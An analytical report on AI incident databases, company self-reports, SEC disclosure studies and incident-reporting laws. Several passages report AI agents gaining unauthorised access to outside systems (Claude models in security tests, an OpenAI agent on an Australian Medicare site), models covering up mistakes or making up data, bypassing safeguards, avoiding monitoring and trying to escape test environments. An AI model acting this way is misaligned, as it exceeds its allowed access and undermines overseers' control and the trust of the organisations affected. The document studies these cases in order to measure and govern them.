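Some records lack the name of the company or person responsible. In the data of Richards and colleagues, editors had identified both the developer and the deployer in 71.5% of incidents, only one of them in about 19%, and neither in 9.4%. Deepfakes made up 80% of the incidents with neither name. The names were often missing because someone had posted the fake image or video anonymously on social media.

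These gaps can skew counts of incidents by company. Incidents involving an image generator that people use anonymously may never be listed under the supplier's name, whereas a carmaker can usually be identified from the crashed car. If the number of "unknown" entries later falls, investigators have not necessarily become better at tracing developers, because the AIID's editors now discourage that label.

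### Harms without a date

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out that the AIID and AIAAIC both define an incident as a single event, and that AIAAIC adds that it should be sudden. Harms that build up without a single triggering event are therefore unlikely to appear. For example, an image generator that copies a particular painting could produce an incident, but a gradual fall in what illustrators can charge would be much harder to record. The paper does not infer such long-term harms from individual incidents, because that would have required speculation.

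People also conceal some uses of AI. A student who submits a chatbot's essay as their own, or an employee who uses a forbidden tool at work, has good reason not to report it. Such uses may be very common and still produce few reports.

The scope rule makes the databases miss harms such as a decline in illustrators' pay. But if editors accepted every plausible long-term effect, they would have to decide how many incidents that decline represented. Surveys of illustrators would measure it better. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about very common harms, such as sexual deepfakes made without consent, and about harms too private for anyone to report.

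### What 1,331 child-related incidents show

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, used the three main databases to study harm to children. They collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which someone under 18 plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it. Of these, 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. After a pilot, two researchers independently classified each incident by the harm to the child, the wider harm to society and one main cause, then settled disagreements by consensus.

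Harm to dignity and identity was the largest category of harm to the child, with 475 incidents, followed by psychological harm with 409. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation together accounted for 447 incidents, a third of the total.

| Main cause | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How people or organisations deployed and governed the system | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse or abuse | 297 | 22% |
| Technical failure of the model | 196 | 15% |
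| Handling of private data | 59 | 4% |

Jiao and colleagues conclude that testing a model by itself can't anticipate the harms most often documented for children. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into fake nudes. The girls had never used the app, so nothing they did could have triggered age checks or warnings aimed at its users. At a school near Baltimore, a weapons-detection system mistook a bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. The software made an ordinary error, but no one had to confirm the alarm before the police responded.

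The figures for causes are less reliable than the individual cases. On a sample of 150 incidents, the researchers' agreement on the main cause was 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. By convention, a value between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. Agreement on the category of harm was somewhat higher, at 0.73. The researchers found it hard to separate similar causes, such as breaking social expectations and breaking rules. They also assigned each incident only one main cause, so the Baltimore case counts as a technical failure even though the school's procedure made it much worse.

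The sources are mostly in English, and the researchers did not record countries, so the figures can't show where children are most at risk. Every account came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came directly from a child. One product can generate many incidents, and the databases may hold separate records of related events.

Slow harms are probably scarce in the data. Fake nudes at a school can bring in parents and the police within days, whereas a child's growing dependence on a chatbot may never produce an event that a newspaper would report. The researchers classified only 79 incidents as addiction or compulsive use, and they warn against concluding that sexualisation is more common than emotional dependence on a chatbot.

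*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a method from the economist Charles Manski for calculating how far missing cases could change the results. If *s* is a category's share of the recorded incidents and *ρ* is the fraction of all incidents that went unrecorded, the category's true share lies between *s*(1 − *ρ*) and *s*(1 − *ρ*) + *ρ*. The lower figure assumes that none of the missing incidents belongs to the category, and the upper figure assumes that all of them do.

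For sexualisation and exploitation, *s* is 447 ÷ 1,331, or about 34%. If the databases missed half of all child-related incidents, the true share could be anywhere from 17% to 67%, and if they missed nine in ten, anywhere from 3% to 93%. The extremes are unlikely, but ruling them out would take some knowledge of the missing cases, which a larger sample from the same newspapers would not provide.

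### Why a count can rise

The number of recorded incidents in a year is the product of three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × chance that a harm gets recorded

Exposure is how much people use a system, measured in units such as users, queries or miles. The chance that a harm is recorded depends on the press and the database's editors. A rising count may therefore mean that people are using AI more, that each use has become more harmful, that journalists are reporting more of the harm or that editors are adding more of the reports.

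The AIID's count for 2025 was 55% higher than its count for 2024, but the count alone is not enough to determine how harm per use changed. If use had tripled and the chance of a harm being recorded had stayed the same, harm per use would have fallen by almost half, since 1.55 ÷ 3 is about 0.52. If use had stayed the same and each harm had become 55% more likely to enter the database, harm per use would not have changed.

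Press attention can also raise or lower the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, notes that public interest in AI leads to more reports just as use is growing, which makes the two appear more closely linked than they are. But as AI becomes routine, a single failure may no longer be news. The authors suspect, but have not measured, that this growing under-reporting has a much larger effect. The balance probably differs by subject, since a chatbot's invented legal citation was a novelty in 2023 but a fatal crash is still likely to make the news.

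Separating the explanations takes data from outside the database:

| What may have grown | Data that would help |
|---|---|
| Use | Users, queries, automated decisions or miles in each period |
| Harm per use | Counts that don't depend on the press, such as compulsory crash reports or repeated surveys, divided by use |
| Press reporting | The share of a known set of harms, such as court cases, that the press covered in each period |
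| Editing | The number of active submitters and editors, the size of the backlog, the date each record was added and any change of rules |

The AIID's operators could publish much of the editing data themselves. Usage data is harder to get, because companies hold most of it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests that researchers work with the organisations that deploy AI and use their private audit data to study failures that someone caught in time. Aviation already has a mature confidential system for reporting such failures.

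### A count is not a safety rate

Suppose chatbot A has 200 million users and 40 recorded incidents in a year, while chatbot B has 5 million users and 10 incidents. A has four times as many incidents, but B's rate is ten times as high, at 2 per million users compared with 0.2 for A. A trust score based on raw counts would wrongly rank A below B.

Even these rates are comparable only if journalists cover both products equally well. If the database had half of A's incidents but only a tenth of B's, the true totals would be 80 and 100, and the rates would be 0.4 and 20 per million, a fiftyfold difference. The number of users is also a crude measure of exposure, since one person may ask a chatbot for a recipe once a month and another may talk to it all evening.

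*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* also suggests the E-value as a check on such comparisons. It measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to fully explain an observed difference. For an observed risk ratio RR, the formula is RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)). If highly automated systems appeared to cause harm at twice the rate of others, the E-value would be 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To explain that difference, a hidden factor would have to be linked to both high automation and harm by a risk ratio of at least 3.4 each.

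A comparison from an incident database can be less reliable than it looks, because uneven reporting directly changes the ratio. If journalists were twice as likely to report failures of highly automated systems as failures of other systems, that alone would produce a ratio of 2 where no real difference existed.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases with good enough data to calculate an incident rate. The US road-safety regulator requires companies to report certain crashes, so the count doesn't depend on press interest. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimated that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025. The number of reports nearly doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

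The 2025 mileage is the weak point because the researchers had to estimate it from Waymo's public milestones and the average of two figures for Waymo's share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using only one of those figures would put the 2025 rate at roughly 4.4 or 7.5 per million miles, so the rate fell either way. The fall doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers, which would require a comparable rate for people. One crash can also produce several reports.

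For chatbots, the same researchers had to rely on much weaker evidence. They asked how often chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. They found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Using OpenAI's published figures and estimates of web traffic, they estimated that this happened in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Conversations in which users sought this support rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful responses fell from about 60% to a third.

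The researchers have only medium confidence in that trend, which rests on the assumption that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. When they allowed for error in their estimates, their model assigned a 59% weight to the conclusion that use had risen but harm per use had not, and 32% to the conclusion that the data were inconclusive. These uncertainties are much less likely to account for the gap between a dozen records and several million conversations. Journalists rarely have anything to report about a bad answer in a private conversation unless someone is injured, and most of the estimated conversations may not have led to an injury.

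### What incomplete records can establish

The records are still useful, because one well-documented case is enough to show that a kind of harm exists. The Almendralejo case shows that an image tool can harm people who have never used it, no matter how many similar cases the databases miss. A detailed record can also show how a harm happens. After reading about the Baltimore case, a school could require a staff member to look at the image before anyone calls the police, even without knowing how often such systems fail.

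Records can also establish a minimum number of harms, but only if someone checks that the cases are genuine and separate. An allegation alone does not prove that harm occurred. Mengesha and colleagues' search of the OECD's monitor for chatbot self-harm cases returned 77 matches for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three individual cases remained. Some duplicates arise because the monitor's software groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a follow-up story published a week later can become a new entry.

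Trends can be informative if a database misses the same share of harms each year. If it records 5% of a certain harm every year, a doubling of its count reflects a real doubling, even though the count is far too low. But it is hard to show that the percentage has stayed the same when editors, rules and press interest have all changed. A lack of records supports almost no conclusion, since there may have been nobody in a position to notice the harm.

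Often the most practical thing the records can show is that a type of incident recurs. Richards and colleagues found 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, several of them with emergency vehicles. In one, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck on an Indiana interstate, and a woman died. In another, a Tesla hit a parked police car in California. These records give engineers and regulators good reason to test how driver-assistance systems respond to stationary emergency vehicles, although they can't establish how often Autopilot fails per mile or whether it fails more often than a rival's system.

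## What companies report about themselves

A company's own account of an incident (a self-report) can include facts that journalists rarely have. AI companies keep logs of what their systems did before a failure. They can also measure how much their systems are used. For example, Tesla can look up how many miles its cars have driven on Autopilot, and OpenAI can count ChatGPT's conversations.

A company's own report can explain what caused an incident. A reporter writing about a chatbot's harmful answer may have only a screenshot, whereas the developer can check which version of the model produced the answer and what instructions it had. Self-reports can also reveal incidents that nobody outside the company noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the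 systems of three organisations during security tests. According to the news site The State of AI, two of the three organisations had not noticed.

Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, which works out to about one incident per 47,000 runs. Nobody could calculate such a rate from news articles. A company's logs may also contain near harms that seldom make the news, such as a dangerous action that an engineer stopped.

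Self-reports leave out events that the company never noticed or chose not to publish. Hadan, Hadi Mogavi and colleagues (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethical incidents involving AI and concluded that developers and users report too few of them. An outsider can't tell a company that had no incidents from one that didn't look for any. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April 2026, but the company found it only when it searched its logs in late July.

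### How long disclosure took in 2026

Two disclosures from 2026 include enough dates to show separately how long the company took to find an incident and how long it took to tell anyone. One is Anthropic's account of its security tests. The other concerns an OpenAI agent that gained unauthorised access to a website for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, a government agency, runs the site.

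| | Anthropic's test incidents | OpenAI's Medicare incident |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | Earliest in April | 18 June (19 June in Australia) |
| What prompted the company to look | OpenAI's disclosure of another incident on 21 July | The same incident, at the AI company Hugging Face |
| Company had found it | By 24 July | By 12 August |
| Company told those affected | 27 July | 10 September |
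| Public announcement | 30 July, by Anthropic | 24 September, by Australia's prime minister |

The dates for Anthropic come from the company's account and from Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Even if the earliest incident happened on the last day of April, Anthropic took 85 days to identify it. The company then took three days to notify the affected organisations and another three to publish.

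OpenAI emailed Services Australia 83 days after the Medicare breach, counting in Australian time. Its security team had documented the breach by day 54, 29 days before the email. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs these dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's figure of 84 days, which most of the press repeated, counts from the US date of the breach.

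According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI planned to finish investigating before briefing the agencies in detail, and later conceded that it should have shared its early findings sooner. A company needs some time to work out what happened, but it can send a short warning first and the details later. With such a warning, Services Australia could have started checking its server in August.

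The government was responsible for some of the later delay. OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The prime minister's office did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

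The Hugging Face incident led both companies to search old records, and each found its own incident that way rather than through routine monitoring. Fortune (2026) also reports that Anthropic began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure. A prominent incident can therefore lead to a cluster of self-reports about older events. A chart based on publication dates would show a burst of incidents between July and September 2026, although at least some of them happened in spring or early summer. The AIID's rule of using the date of the harmful event avoids this.

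OpenAI began a voluntary reporting scheme on 16 September, six days after its email to Australia. It published six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, such as models covering up mistakes or making up data, according to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026). The Medicare incident was not among them. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests this was because the scheme puts cases that affect a third party on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI aims to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. Waiting until the third party has fixed its system may be justified for security reasons, but it also means that cases with an outside victim can be the last to appear.

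A company that reports its own incident also chooses how to describe it. When OpenAI disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unanticipated ways, it said it did not consider any of these actions breaches. Readers had no independent evidence to check this claim, so a database editor should attribute the description to OpenAI.

### Tens of thousands of cases under internal review

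Companies know of many more cases than they have published. Mills (2026) reported on the news site Axios on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In each, an advanced model had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard or trying to avoid monitoring. The total could still grow well beyond that.

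Mills relied on unnamed sources, and the figure combines internal tests with real-world events, and successful attempts with unsuccessful ones. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

A large number of cases is also unsurprising because the companies run so many tests. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of experiments. At that rate, about 670,000 runs would produce 10,000 attempts, and Mills's sources said that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Anthropic designed those tasks to be impossible to complete without escaping, so the 1.5% rate doesn't apply to ordinary use.

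The "tens of thousands" of cases are not directly comparable to the AIID's roughly 1,700 incidents, so the two figures do not show that the database misses more than nine in ten incidents. Many of the cases would not qualify for the AIID, because a blocked attempt inside a laboratory usually involves neither harm nor near harm as the editors define it. The comparison would also be unfair to the companies that test the most. If a trust score counted every problem a company found in its own tests, a company could improve its score by testing less.

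### Two studies of US securities filings

US securities law requires listed companies to file annual reports (Form 10-K), quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) and reports of certain major events (Form 8-K) with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies can face liability for misleading statements. Two studies published in autumn 2026 looked for AI incidents in these filings.

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) started with the 1,389 AIID incidents dated 2019 to 2026 in a 27 July 2026 copy of the database. They matched 307 of these to 21 US-listed companies. Most of the others involved private companies, individuals, general classes such as "scammers", or names that they could not confidently link to a listed company. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounted for 238 of the 307.

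For each incident, Chincholikar and Chawla searched the company's filings from the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure they found.

| Most specific disclosure in the filings | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A directly related legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
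| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The seven incidents in the top two rows mostly involved large costs or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million adjustment for restructuring Cruise, its self-driving car company. The researchers found no such disclosure for any of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other harmful content, or any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

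Seven is an upper estimate. A second coder disagreed with the classification of all three incidents in the legal-consequence row, and the total could be as low as five depending on how those disagreements are settled. To check for disclosures their keyword searches had missed, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 incidents in the bottom two rows. They found none, but with a sample that small, the true miss rate could still be as high as 7%, or roughly 20 of the 300 incidents. Even with those 20 added, fewer than one incident in ten would have a specific disclosure.

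Allmendinger and colleagues asked whether companies had warned investors about the type of harm that later occurred. From their merged collection of 9,001 incidents, they selected the 1,901 for which a company involved had an annual filing in force beforehand and filed another annual or quarterly report afterwards. They used language models to sort both the incidents and every passage about AI in the filings' risk sections into 24 types of risk. The main model's labels agreed closely with a human coder's on a sample of 100 incidents.

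They then checked whether the incident's type of risk appeared in the company's last filing before the incident and in its next filing afterwards. A separate company report of the incident, such as a Form 8-K, also counted as disclosure afterwards.

| | Disclosed before the incident | Not disclosed before the incident |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed afterwards | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

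In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors that its AI could produce harmful content. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not warn of that type of harm in its filings before or after the event.

Across the data, companies had disclosed the type of risk, before or after the event, for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation or damage to the supply of reliable information. This gap was not just because companies write more about system failures in general. When the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents in a given year, companies had disclosed the type of risk beforehand for 29% of harms to society, compared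 with 1% in the actual data.

Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in a filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies' own incidents do not seem to have prompted the change. The researchers found 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of risk, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. Most came after the release of ChatGPT, when many companies added warnings about AI at about the same time.

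### Why the two headline figures differ

Chincholikar and Chawla found no specific disclosure for 97.7% of incidents, while Allmendinger and colleagues found no disclosure for 50%. The figures differ mainly because only Allmendinger and colleagues count a general warning as disclosure. For example, if Microsoft warned that "AI algorithms may be flawed" and its chatbot then invented facts, they would count the risk as disclosed, but Chincholikar and Chawla would not because the warning doesn't identify the incident.

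Recalculating the 307 incidents gives a disclosure rate of 93% if any general language about the same technology or the same harm counts, and 30% if the language must match both. The other study's 50% lies between these, which makes sense because its test required the right type of harm but not the right product.

The only measure the two studies share is how often companies reported the incident itself, and their results are close. Chincholikar and Chawla found that companies had done so in 4 of 307 cases, or 1.3%. Allmendinger and colleagues found 33 of 1,901, or 1.7%, even though they used three databases and also included foreign companies that file with the SEC. These figures are useful for judging whether investors can learn about a particular incident from a company's filings, while the 50% figure is better for judging whether the company had warned of the danger at all.

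Neither study covers companies that don't file with the SEC. Allmendinger and colleagues linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet, but OpenAI was private and had no filings to examine.

### Why leaving an incident out need not break the law

Companies have to tell investors about material risks and events, those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Whether an uncertain event is material depends on how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A false AI-generated image in Google's search results could badly hurt the person in it but have too little effect on Alphabet to matter to an investor.

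The SEC's Form 8-K has a dedicated item for material cybersecurity incidents but none for AI incidents. An AIID record may also contain only an allegation, or name a company that played a minor role. In 14 of the 307 incidents, the listed company had only hosted someone else's content or system. According to both studies, a missing disclosure is therefore not evidence of a breach.

The law also treats silence differently from a misleading statement. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors cannot sue under a main anti-fraud rule over a pure omission, although the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements. Writing that something "may" happen when it already has can be riskier than saying nothing. The SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook, the education company Pearson and Altaba, formerly Yahoo. A federal appeals court allowed investors to bring similar claims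 against Facebook, but other appeals courts apply the principle more narrowly and the Supreme Court has not resolved the question.

A company whose AI has already caused a documented harm should check whether its old warning is still accurate. Few companies seem to revise their warnings after an incident. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to add wording about the product, technology or harm involved.

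In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose a dedicated item for AI incidents on Form 8-K. They also want to reverse changes made in 2012 that let large private firms avoid public reporting, which would bring in more of the companies that neither study could cover. Their proposal would still require companies to disclose only material incidents, so it would do little to reveal harms that cost the company nothing.

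### What reporting laws require

Safety laws focus on harm or danger rather than investors' interests. These laws can differ widely, as two European and two American sets of rules show.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after the provider becomes aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The market surveillance authority where the incident happened | No routine publication |
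| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice (the most powerful general-purpose models) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
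| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |

Article 73 will have little effect for some time because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, according to National Law Review. The reporting duty for developers of general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers that don't sign the voluntary code of practice must still report serious incidents "without undue delay" under the Act.

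California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower than the AIID's definition of an incident. It covers death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model or by unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

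All of the deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so none would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare incident. The following 29 days were longer than any of the deadlines, but the incident probably would not have qualified in California, since nobody was hurt. It fits the European code's category for cybersecurity breaches better, although it's unclear whether that category would cover a breach in Australia. Any report under these rules would have gone to a European or American regulator, and the rules would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

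### Comparing the rules by design

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* sets out seven dimensions for comparing such systems: the policy goal, who submits and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the risk must have materialised, how the duty to report is enforced, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report.

The laws cover different types of incident largely because they have different goals. California and New York mainly want warning of catastrophes, and California's reports go to the office that handles earthquakes and wildfires. The EU is also regulating products on its market, so it includes violations of fundamental rights. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, the provider of a hiring system that unlawfully rejected older applicants might have to report that under Article 73. A developer would have no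 reason to report it under SB 53.

In all four cases, the duty to report falls mainly on whoever built or supplied the system. The EU also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to tell the provider about a serious incident. This matters because a hospital or employer will often notice a failure before the developer does. California also lets the public submit reports.

The rules mostly require companies to report only after harm has occurred. California's clause on deceptive models is an exception, and the European code's category for cybersecurity breaches can also cover an event in which nobody was injured. But none of the four systems would collect the full range of near harms that the AIID's editors accept. Companies would not have to report most of the cases that Mills described, even if they were useful warnings.

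The EU can fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The American fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, so its reputation may be a stronger reason to comply.

None of these systems lets a company report anonymously to the regulator, but California removes identifying details from its annual summary and exempts the individual reports from its public records law. This may make companies more willing to report in detail, but it also prevents anyone from using the summary to count a particular company's incidents.

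The European rules are the most detailed about what follows a report. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect the investigation. The code asks developers to update their reports at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and to submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These later reports may be more useful than the first, because a company will rarely understand the cause within two or five days.

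### Should the public see the reports?

There is some evidence that publication itself makes companies safer. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit that publicly named AI companies whose systems made more errors for some groups than for others. The companies later narrowed those gaps. A confidential report to a regulator would not create the same pressure from customers, investors and the press.

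The argument for confidentiality is that people report more when they have less to fear. Chincholikar and Chawla cite research from other safety-critical industries, which found that the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on reporting incentives and on whether a confidential or non-punitive channel exists. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs a site where companies can confidentially share AI incidents such as model tampering and voice cloning, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

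A regulator could name the company when it publishes a serious incident and release near harms only in anonymised form. If someone has died, the family and other users have a strong claim to know, and the company may not be able to keep the event secret anyway. If an engineer stopped a dangerous action in time, there may be no victim to inform, and the company would probably not report the event if it expected publicity.

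The United States has no general federal system of either kind for AI, although it requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for a national database to which companies could report AI incidents and emerging threats. Several groups also support the idea, including the Federation of American Scientists and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

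Reports from the public can fill some of the gaps in companies' own reports. A patient can notice a false entry in her medical record that the software's developer cannot detect, and she has no commercial reason to keep quiet. But she may not know which product was involved or why it failed, so someone still has to ask the company. Public channels also need staff to sort the serious reports from the rest. Tom's Hardware reported that Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for Services Australia, said the inbox that received OpenAI's email was prone to hoaxes.

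New reporting channels and laws will raise the number of reported incidents even if the number of harmful events stays the same. A researcher could test whether New York's law made companies more open by taking incidents that were already public and checking how many the companies had reported before and after the law took effect. Chincholikar and Chawla offer their figures as a baseline for this comparison. If the reports are confidential, only the regulator could match them to public incidents, unless it published enough detail for others to identify the incidents.

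## Calculating how often developers respond

A response rate is a fraction:

response rate = incidents with at least one qualifying response ÷ all incidents in the stated set

The developer response rate depends on who may respond, what counts as a response, which incidents are included and how long a company has to answer. These choices can change the result tenfold. The same copy of the AIID, downloaded in March 2025, gives a rate of 5.0%, 3.9% or 0.5%.

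In Incident 1558, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell wrote to the judge nine days after filing a defective motion and admitted the errors. If a deployer's letter to a court counts as a response, the incident has one. If only developers' responses count, the incident must be excluded from the calculation because the record doesn't name the AI tool's developer. If a response must be unprompted, the letter is a doubtful case because opposing counsel had found the errors.

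### Who may respond

From December 2022, the AIID invited organisations to respond to incidents in which they were involved. McGregor (2022) announced this to the database's mailing list in *AI Incident Database System Updates and Recent Developments*. The idea came from computer security, where organisations report attacks on themselves so that others can prepare. Schwartz (2022), in *Introducing AI Incident Responses*, wrote that AI had no comparable process and promised that the website would publicly credit companies that took part.

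The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* gives the original definition of a response as a public, official statement from an entity allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the AI system in the incident. The statement typically explains what happened, why, and what the entity has done or will do to repair the harm and prevent a repeat.

One of the page's two examples is from July 2016, when a security robot made by Knightscope collided with a 16-month-old boy in a Californian shopping centre. Knightscope published a "field incident report" with its account of the collision, details of the robot's sensors and an apology. The page notes that the company wrote little about preventing another collision, but still counts the report as a response.

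The other example doesn't fit the definition. Facebook announced that it had removed a network of fake accounts with AI-generated profile photos that had pushed political messages on its platform. According to the page, Facebook did not deploy the attack, but its announcement counts because a platform has a responsibility to protect its users. Schwartz's invitation was broader still, covering entities "directly or indirectly involved" in an incident.

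A researcher can reasonably include platforms, but must then include them in both the numerator and the denominator. If Facebook's announcement counts as a response, the denominator must also include every incident in which a platform carried harmful material and said nothing.

Allmendinger and colleagues used a clearer rule in their study of securities filings that would also work for responses. Following the EU AI Act, they link an incident to an organisation that provided or deployed the system that caused the harm. A person who uses AI privately does not count as a deployer. They also attribute a brand or subsidiary to the company that owned it at the time. Under this rule, the calculation would exclude a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate but include the supplier of the app.

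### What the Cambridge study counted

The most detailed figures on responses come from Richards and colleagues, the three Cambridge researchers who studied 962 AIID incidents and 4,743 reports. The AIID's editors began tagging reports they considered responses at the beginning of 2023. The researchers counted an incident as having a response if at least one of its reports had this tag. They then read all 638 reports attached to those incidents to see what the tags referred to.

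| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents with a tagged response | 48 ÷ 962 | 5.0% |
| Reports tagged as responses | 163 ÷ 4,743 | 3.4% |
| New incidents with a response since tagging began | Counts not given | 5.8% |
| Tagged reports that meet the original definition | 5 ÷ 163 | 3.1% |
| Incidents with a tagged response that meets it | At most 5 ÷ 962 | 0.5% |

The 5.0% is a response rate as the formula defines it. The 3.4% is a share of documents, so it would fall if editors added twenty more news articles about a single crash. The 5.8% is a fairer test of the AIID's scheme because it leaves out incidents that editors entered before response tagging began.

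One incident had 28 tagged responses and seven had at least five, while 25 had only one. A company would normally issue one or two official statements about an incident, so the high counts suggested that editors were tagging something else.

The 48 incidents also had about 13 reports each in the database, compared with 4.5 for the other 914. Companies may be more likely to respond when a case is famous. But editors who collect more articles about an incident also have more chances to find a response, so a developer may have responded to an incident that has no tag.

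### What counts as a response

Richards and colleagues concluded that 97% of the tagged reports did not meet the AIID's definition. Many recorded reactions from people who were not responsible for the system. Incident 597, in which fake nude images of female students circulated at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had 21 tagged responses. The first was a letter in which one parent urged others to demand more from the school. Later reports covered the school's promises, a police investigation and a bill in Congress. Nobody had publicly identified the developer or deployer, so neither could have responded.

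Other tagged reports contained what the researchers call indirect acknowledgement, in which a responsible company answered a journalist or regulator but volunteered no statement. The company often blamed someone else. When *Sports Illustrated* was accused of publishing AI-generated articles under invented authors, a spokesperson for its publisher said an outside supplier had assured the company that humans wrote them. After researchers found high error rates in a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, the developer's spokesperson said customers had been able to tailor it.

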